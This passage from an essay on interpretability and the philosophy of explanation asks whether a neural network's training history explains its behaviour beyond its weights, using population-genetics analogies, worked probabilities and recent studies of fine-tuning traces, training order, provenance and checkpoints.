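| Selection for A (B is 10% less fit) | 1.6 |
| Selection for the minority trait | 1.0002 |

If selection favours A, then A had a good chance of taking over from either starting point, so its success is weak evidence of where it started. If selection opposes A, its success depended more on a large head start. Selection for the majority trait preserves a lot of information about the starting point because an early lead tends to grow. Selection for the minority trait erases early leads, as in Sober's population with an even split between two types.

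In general, Sober and Steel can only partly rank the processes. The two processes above drift in the table always preserve more than drift, and the two below it always preserve less, provided that j is less than half the population in the frequency-dependent cases. The order within each pair depends on details such as relative fitness. If B were three times as fit as A, for example, selection against A would give a ratio of 244 and move to the top of the table.

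Mutation allows a population to leave 100%, so the convergence theorem applies to all five processes and the information eventually disappears. But life on Earth is only about 3.8 billion years old, so how fast the information decays matters more than what happens after infinite time. Sober and Steel show that their ranking still holds after a long but finite time if mutations are rare enough.

The ranking fits a principle that Darwin used to infer common ancestry. Whales and fish both have fins, but this is weak evidence of a close relationship, because fins help any animal that swims. Similarities that are useless or harmful are better evidence. The same should hold for neural networks. Almost any large collection of English text would teach a network correct grammar, so its grammar is weak evidence of which texts it learned from. If the network repeats a strange mistake that appears in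 only one set of articles, that may be strong evidence that it learned from them.

### When an older ancestor is easier to infer

The data processing inequality implies that the present tells us at least as much about recent events as about older ones, but only if the events lie along a single chain. Suppose an ancient ancestor has 100 living descendants, and only two of them also descend from a more recent ancestor. The recent ancestor screens off the ancient one for those two, but not for the other 98, whose lines of descent never passed through it, so the living descendants together can tell us more about the ancient ancestor than about the recent one.

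For example, suppose a trait has two equally likely forms, and each of the 98 descendants has the ancient ancestor's form with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If we guess that the ancient ancestor had the form most of them have, we will be right more than 99.99% of the time. Suppose also that the recent ancestor had the ancient one's form with probability 0.9, and that each of the recent ancestor's two descendants has the recent ancestor's form with probability 0.8. Even using all 100 descendants, we can identify the recent ancestor's form only about 93% of the time.

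Branching can therefore make up for information lost over time. Relatives that share part of a line of descent provide partly redundant evidence about an ancestor. Sober and Steel report that descendants provide the most information when each has its own separate line, if the trait has two forms that change into each other at equal rates, but that this can fail for traits with five or more forms when there are enough descendants.

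### What a network's weights can hold

The training data for a large language model usually takes up far more space than the weights. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with 8 billion weights, which take up about 32 gigabytes, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which take up about 7 terabytes. Even if we could compress the text to a tenth of its size, there would be far more possible datasets than possible sets of weights. So even if training is deterministic, many different datasets must lead to the same weights.

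To estimate how much a network stores, the researchers trained small language models, with up to 20 million weights, on random sequences. These contain no general patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the datasets grew, the stored information levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure also holds for the 8-billion-weight model, it can store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the size of its training data. With real text, once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and more about general patterns. The researchers predict that a standard test could not detect whether an average passage was in a modern model's training data.

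### Recovering the subject of the training

Networks retain some parts of their history much better than others. The clearest traces come from *fine-tuning* (further training that adapts an existing network) on data about one narrow subject.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 networks fine-tuned in this way, some on false facts about a subject such as baking and others on risky financial advice. They gave each network and its original version the same 10,000 unrelated texts and compared their *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Even on the first few tokens, the average difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning. For one network, the words most associated with this difference included "Culinary", and adding the difference to the network's activations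 made it write about baking when asked for a joke.

An AI agent that had these results and could prompt the networks five times identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning data in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results. But the agent with the results worked out most of the details in only 30% of cases, and the method requires the original network for comparison. The traces also depended on how narrow the data were. Adding one part of ordinary web text to ten parts of fine-tuning data weakened them considerably, and fine-tuning for general conversation left little or no trace.

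A second method estimates how much of the data came from each source. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, on known mixtures of three to ten categories of text, such as types of news story. They drew a straight path from the original weights to the final ones and measured how strongly examples from each category would push the network along it. A small program trained on other known mixtures then converted these measurements into proportions. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing that all categories were equally common. The straight path gave better estimates than the real intermediate weights, a result the researchers attribute to noise in real training. The method requires the original weights and samples from the same sources.

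Recovering the texts themselves is much harder. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through public text for passages that together would push a network's original weights towards its fine-tuned ones. In one test, the network had been fine-tuned on news stories sorted into four topics, and the researchers searched Wikipedia passages. A new network trained on the 1,000 selected passages classified 80% of news stories correctly, compared with about 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. On film reviews and a 14-way classification task, the selected passages fell much further short of the real data. Even in the successful test, the search found a substitute for the training data. We should expect this if training is not one-to-one, since quite different texts can push the weights in a similar direction.

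### Recovering the order of the training

Networks also retain some information about when they learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights in six stages. Each stage taught it facts about a different group of famous people, whose names had been replaced with made-up ones. After training, the average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A *probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, distinguished names from the first stage from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names that were not in its training data.

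The researchers then trained the model on all six groups together for 30 passes through the shuffled data. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. But retraining the model on just one earlier group moved that group to the "most recent" end of the line, overwriting the trace of its original place in the order. Individual training questions left a weaker trace. Probes correctly identified which of two stages a question came from only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training they did no better than chance. The experiments used small models and artificial data, so it isn't clear how much of this holds for ordinary training.

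A weak trace can still be strong evidence when there are enough examples. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer could prove that someone else's model came from theirs. Models tend to remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the training data, the predictions of a model derived from theirs should therefore correlate with the order of the data, while an unrelated model's should not. The correlations were small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 couldn't be distinguished from chance with a thousand examples, but with a million it is ten standard errors from zero.

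The researchers tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The tester must already have the original training order, so the test can check a proposed history against a model but cannot reconstruct an unknown one.

A later state can nonetheless reveal mistakes in the records of its past. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that one widely used Pythia model had almost certainly been trained on data that still contained duplicates, contrary to its documentation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar problem in a set of small Pythia models that supposedly had different starting weights. Some of those weights did differ at first, but they were identical after one step, apparently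 because something had reset them. The paper also describes a simple trace of training order. Each token has its own row of weights, and the rows for rare tokens stay largely untouched until those tokens appear in the data. The set of untouched rows at a given step therefore shows whether two models have seen the same data in the same order.

### Real traces and good guesses

If someone correctly names a network's training data after looking at its weights, the answer may not have come from the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a language model asked to name the data from the weights may be guessing from what it knows about popular public datasets.

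Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tested what Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, could tell about neural networks' training from the networks themselves. Given parts of three small language models trained on English, Python code and Japanese in Roman letters, Claude said "English" in all 15 attempts. Some of those answers were right, but they carried no information about the training data because they never varied. Claude did better on other questions, recognising all ten untrained networks as untrained and identifying three of the four Atari games that different networks had learned to play.

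This doesn't show that the weights had lost the information about language. In the study that Kundu was replicating, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the correct language in all six attempts on similar networks. Programs trained for the task may also help. *Imprint Reader* (2026) presents a method for training a model to describe in ordinary language what another model learned from a change to its weights, and to decline when the change contains no reliable information.

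### Why recoverability doesn't settle what explains

The weights can screen off the history whether they reveal a lot or a little about it. If we change the worked example so that history 1 always leads to type 1 weights and history 2 always leads to type 2, the weights give the full bit of information about the history. If the histories instead lead to type 1 weights with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.54, the weights give only about 0.0003 bits. In both cases, a network with type 1 weights gives the false answer with probability 0.8, and learning its history doesn't change that probability.

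If the two probabilities were exactly equal, the weights would carry no information about which history had occurred and, by the data processing inequality, neither would the behaviour. The difference between the histories would then not help to explain the behaviour, but only because it had no effect on it. The screening-off argument relies on a different reason. But low mutual information doesn't always mean that a cause has little effect. If the developer always used history 1, the mutual information would be zero because the history would never vary, even though history 2 would have made the false answer much less likely.

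A state can also perfectly preserve a fact that explains nothing about the effect. A developer could store the date of a training run in a few weights that the network never uses. Anyone could then read the date from the weights, but the date would not explain the network's answers, just as the chalk on Hitchcock's cue ball does not explain the shot.

Conversely, a history can explain a behaviour even when it can't be recovered from the state. The two networks with identical weights, one trained on false news articles and the other on a novel, are an extreme case. Minder and colleagues' experiments suggest a less extreme one. In two of the three models they tested, adding ordinary text made the traces of fine-tuning much harder to read but had much less effect on how well the model absorbed the false facts. The fine-tuning data are still part of why such a model repeats those facts.

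Even if the weights preserved the whole training history, an explanation that cited them would not automatically include that history, because a record of a cause is different from the cause. If a security camera films a burglar breaking a window, the police can learn everything they need from the recording, but they would still explain the broken window by citing the burglar. Similarly, a developer could use such weights to give a historical explanation without consulting the logs, and that explanation would still be about the training.

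## What training history tells us when weights are only partly understood

A developer who has a network's weights can calculate its output for any input and change any part of it precisely, but may still not understand how the network works as a whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who could measure and manipulate every atom at will.

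The first premise of the screening-off argument is about the weights themselves, not anyone's understanding of them, so training history may still be useful evidence for researchers who only partly understand the weights.

### Imperfect tests of the weights

Let R be a *partial reading* of the state, such as the result of a test that sometimes gets the type of weights wrong. Assume that the test's errors are random and have no connection of their own with the history or the effect. Then

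P(E | R and H) = Σ P(E | s) P(s | R and H),

where the sum covers every state s that is still possible given the reading. The history doesn't appear in P(E | s), because the state screens it off. It does appear in P(s | R and H), because it affects which of the remaining states is most likely.

Suppose a test in the worked example identifies the type of weights correctly 85% of the time, and a network tests as type 1. After history 1, 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 of networks have type 1 weights and test as type 1, while 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 have type 2 weights but test as type 1 by mistake. The network therefore has type 1 weights with probability 0.765 / 0.78 ≈ 0.98, and the probability of the false answer is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.79. After history 2, type 1 weights are rarer, so a larger share of the type 1 results are mistakes. The probability of type 1 weights is then 0.59, and the probability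 of the false answer is 0.51.

| How often the test is right | False answer after history 1 and a report of type 1 | False answer after history 2 and a report of type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 85% | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A test that is right half the time gives no information about the weights, so the first row repeats the probabilities for someone who knows nothing about them. Even when the test is right 85% of the time, the history can matter more than the test result. A network with history 1 gives the false answer with probability 0.53 when the test reports type 2, slightly more often than a network with history 2 does when the test reports type 1.

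Some partial readings of the weights screen off the training history, as "type 1 weights" does in the example. A researcher doesn't need to read all the weights if whatever is left out either doesn't affect the behaviour or has no connection with the history.

The gap between 0.79 and 0.51 comes from the researcher's uncertainty about the weights. A better test would shrink the gap without changing how the training led to the answer. So the gap shows that the history is evidence about the behaviour, but does not settle whether the history explains it.

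Overall accuracy also describes a network only partly. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers that started with identical weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but they disagreed on about 3% of the test images. In a longer experiment with five pairs, they disagreed about as often after 50,000 steps of shared training.

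Since the networks in each pair differed only in the order of their early training, that order helps to explain why they classify some images differently. But it may be poor evidence of which images a network will get wrong, because networks with the same order and different starting weights might make different mistakes. When Mutlu trained a new classifier on the networks' activations with 50 labelled images per digit, it was on average about 0.6 percentage points more accurate for networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. With 500 images per digit, the difference almost disappeared.

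Adding more measurements may not screen off the history. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) describes states, drawn from thirteen training runs of a small language model, that had similar loss, accuracy and other summary measures but later developed differently.

### Saphra's argument against studying only finished networks

Researchers also have to interpret what they find in a network, and a plausible interpretation can be wrong. Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models develop during training, thinks this is especially likely when researchers look only at finished networks. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) compares such researchers to people who explained animal behaviour before anyone knew about evolution. For centuries, Europeans believed that small birds felt honoured to raise a cuckoo's chick. The birds did feed the chicks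 eagerly, but it is hard to see that they were being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved.

Biologists call a trait *vestigial* if it has lost its original use, as the human tailbone has, and a *spandrel* if it evolved only as a side effect. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra gives the human chin as a possible spandrel. She thinks training can produce both kinds of trait. A network might rely on a simple pattern early in training, then learn something better but keep the parts that handled the old pattern. Someone who found those parts in the finished network could easily mistake them for the source of its present behaviour.

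This seems to have happened with image classifiers. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one kind of image, such as pictures of cats. Saphra told Quanta Magazine in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that networks perform better when researchers prevent such neurons from developing, even though the neurons look necessary for recognising cats. Later work found that networks need them only early in training, and Biderman and colleagues describe them as a "vestigial remnant" of that period.

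The training history explains why the neurons are there and is evidence against a tempting claim about the finished network. But if the neurons no longer contribute, their history doesn't explain how the network now recognises a cat. Saphra asks what a part does now, whereas selected-effect theorists define a part's function by its past.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can reveal a false interpretation. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which two popular interpretation methods gave plausible results for networks with random weights. If a method finds the same pattern before and after training, the network didn't learn that pattern.

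Saphra wants researchers to combine several kinds of evidence, as biologists did with the eggs of the prinia, an African bird. Biologists now think the eggs' elaborate markings help a prinia tell its own eggs from those that cuckoo finches lay in its nest, though European scientists first thought the markings were camouflage. One piece of evidence is that when nesting birds spread to islands without such parasites, their eggs gradually lose their markings.

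### Syntactic attention in BERT

Saphra and her co-authors looked for similar evidence in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT's many *attention heads* determine how much the model draws on each of the other words when it processes a given word. Some heads specialise in one grammatical relation. For example, in "the bird builds nests", one head may connect "builds" with its object, "nests". By 2019, researchers had observed this specialisation, called *syntactic attention structure*, in fully trained models and found that removing the specialised heads did more damage than removing others.

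Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, first compared 25 finished models that differed only in their random seeds. They found no clear correlation between how much of the structure a model had and how well it predicted hidden words. Nor did the structure correlate with grammar scores on a test made up of pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". (The paper gives R² values of −2821 and −317. A squared correlation can't be negative, so these figures don't tell us how weak the relationship is, but the plotted models show no trend.)

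The researchers then trained three models, examining them at many points. In each, the structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and the grammar score jumped soon afterwards. The error in predicting words fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

Next, they changed the training to either penalise or reward attention between grammatically connected words. The table gives averages over three runs. The grammar score is the proportion of pairs in which the model preferred the correct sentence, so guessing would score about 0.5.

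| Treatment of the structure | Error at 100,000 steps | Grammar at 100,000 steps | Error at 300,000 steps | Grammar at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training lowered the grammar score, although the standard errors at 300,000 steps were large (0.05 for both the suppressed and the untreated models). Promoting it didn't clearly improve grammar and made the models worse at predicting words. Suppressing it for only 3,000 steps made the models slightly better at predicting words, but this advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

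The results also depended on when the suppression ended. After about 6,000 steps, the suppressed models began to learn a different strategy, which seemed to rely more on distant words. If the researchers lifted the suppression well after that point, the structure no longer appeared in a sudden jump. Lifting it while the models were changing strategy produced the worst models.

The order in which the structure and the grammatical ability appeared is evidence that the ability depends on the structure, though something else could have produced both. In the suppression experiment, changing the training changed the models' grammar, so by Woodward's standard the training helps to explain their grammatical ability. This is consistent with screening off, because suppression also left the finished models without the structure.

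The experiment doesn't establish that a normal finished model still uses the structure. A model might need it to learn grammar and later stop relying on it. Researchers can't tell whether this happens by studying models that never had the structure. They would have to let it develop and then remove it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their penalty may have affected something closely related to the structure.

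### Testing the finished network

A defender of the screening-off argument can reply that what each part does now depends only on the finished weights. Researchers can test whether a model still uses an attention head by switching it off and checking whether the model's behavior changes, without consulting training records.

In her essay for The Gradient, Saphra agrees that causal claims require interventions and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no information about training. But she objects that interventions on finished networks can mislead. Switching off one part puts the rest of the network in conditions that never occurred during training, so the network may fail for reasons unrelated to that part's normal role.

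Suppose an old part of a network adds 5 to the score for the false answer, and a part that formed later subtracts 5. Together they have no effect, so switching off both changes nothing. But switching off either one alone may change the answer, and we might conclude from this that both are essential.

Testing every combination of parts would reveal the mistake, so the defender is right in principle. But the standard version of BERT has 144 attention heads, and just switching them on or off gives more than 10⁴³ combinations. Training checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) could help us choose which combinations to test. In this example, they might show the second part forming just as the first stopped being useful.

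Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, give a real example of how hard such tests are to interpret. They trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. The training examples fitted two rules equally well. One is that a valid string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other is that its brackets are properly nested. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, and the researchers tested them on other strings to find out which rule each had learned.

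Models with heads that tracked nesting errors usually followed the nesting rule. Disabling attention patterns made models with one kind of these heads follow the rule less often, but made models with another kind follow it more often. The presence of the second kind was good evidence that a model followed the rule, even though those heads made it do so less often. On familiar strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so a test limited to those strings would have missed both effects.

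This supports Saphra's warning, but the researchers found the problem by testing finished models on unfamiliar strings, not by studying their training. Checkpoints helped explain a different result, that some one-layer models classified unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, although they didn't do this with familiar ones. Other one-layer models often went through a training phase in which their accuracy matched that rule's. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is vestigial and that the network suppresses it only on familiar strings. If so, a vestigial part of a network can still affect how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

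The training also helps explain why some models kept the rule. The rule persisted only in models trained without *weight decay*, which shrinks weights during training. All the one-layer models trained with weight decay ended up counting brackets instead.

### What later studies of checkpoints add

A part of a network can become much more or less important while the network's behaviour stays much the same. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed *features*, patterns of activation that respond to particular kinds of text, through the training of three language models. In one, a Pythia model, grammatical accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% by 4 billion tokens, then stayed stable until training ended at 286 billion. One feature, which responds to "man", contributed to this ability at 1 billion tokens, hardly at all at 4 billion, and again at the end.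 Barez and colleagues therefore warn that an explanation tested at one checkpoint may not hold at another. The example is also a reason not to rely too much on training history, because how little the feature contributed at 4 billion tokens would have been a poor guide to its role in the finished model.

The number of neurons involved in a task can change too. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. In one model, a given level of control over agreement took 42 neurons at 8,000 training steps and 21 at 18,000, all of them among the original 42. The number was back up to 41 at 50,000 steps. Across the models, though, it tended to fall early in training while performance stayed constant.

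The number of neurons a network uses can depend on how it was trained as well as on the task. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a language model with 30 million weights in which 24% of the units in certain layers were nearly unused under one training method. Adjusting how the method shrank the weights reduced this to 1.3% and also lowered the error. The training method therefore helps explain why the first network used fewer units. It also gives someone who has only that network a reason not to assume that the task requires so few.

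Training history can also suggest which features to study. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) identified about 50 features in each of two Pythia models, all of which had been stable for most of training. Removing them all from the smaller finished model raised its prediction error by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for similar features with less stable histories. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, but the difference was clearer in the larger model, at 0.52 compared with 0.14. Data from the first 1% of training could distinguish a feature that would become stable from another feature about four times in five.

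A feature's history is therefore evidence of its importance to the finished network. But the researchers measured that importance by changing the finished network, so the information was already in the weights, and they used the history to decide which features to group together. They also didn't alter any feature's history, so we can't tell whether stability makes a feature important or whether features that are useful from the start tend to survive.

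Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, altered training history to study how *induction heads* form. These are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A" was followed by "B" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "B" more likely after the next "A". The researchers estimated which training examples contributed most to forming these heads. Many were highly repetitive, such as computer markup. Removing up to 10% of the examples, chosen for their high influence, delayed the heads or temporarily suppressed them, while repeating such examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had little effect.

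The heads still ended up with similar strength either way. The influential examples explain why the heads formed when they did, but not why the finished model has them. Similarly, Sober's population reaches an even split from almost any starting point. Learning whether a developer had removed the influential examples would tell us little about how strong the finished model's induction heads are.

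Biderman and colleagues distinguish two questions about which examples are responsible for a behaviour: what would usually happen if we reshuffled the data and trained again, and how much each example affected this particular network in its actual training run. The answers can differ because later examples tend to have more influence. An article near the end of a run might have strongly affected one network's false answer, even if removing the article and retraining in a new order would make little difference on average.
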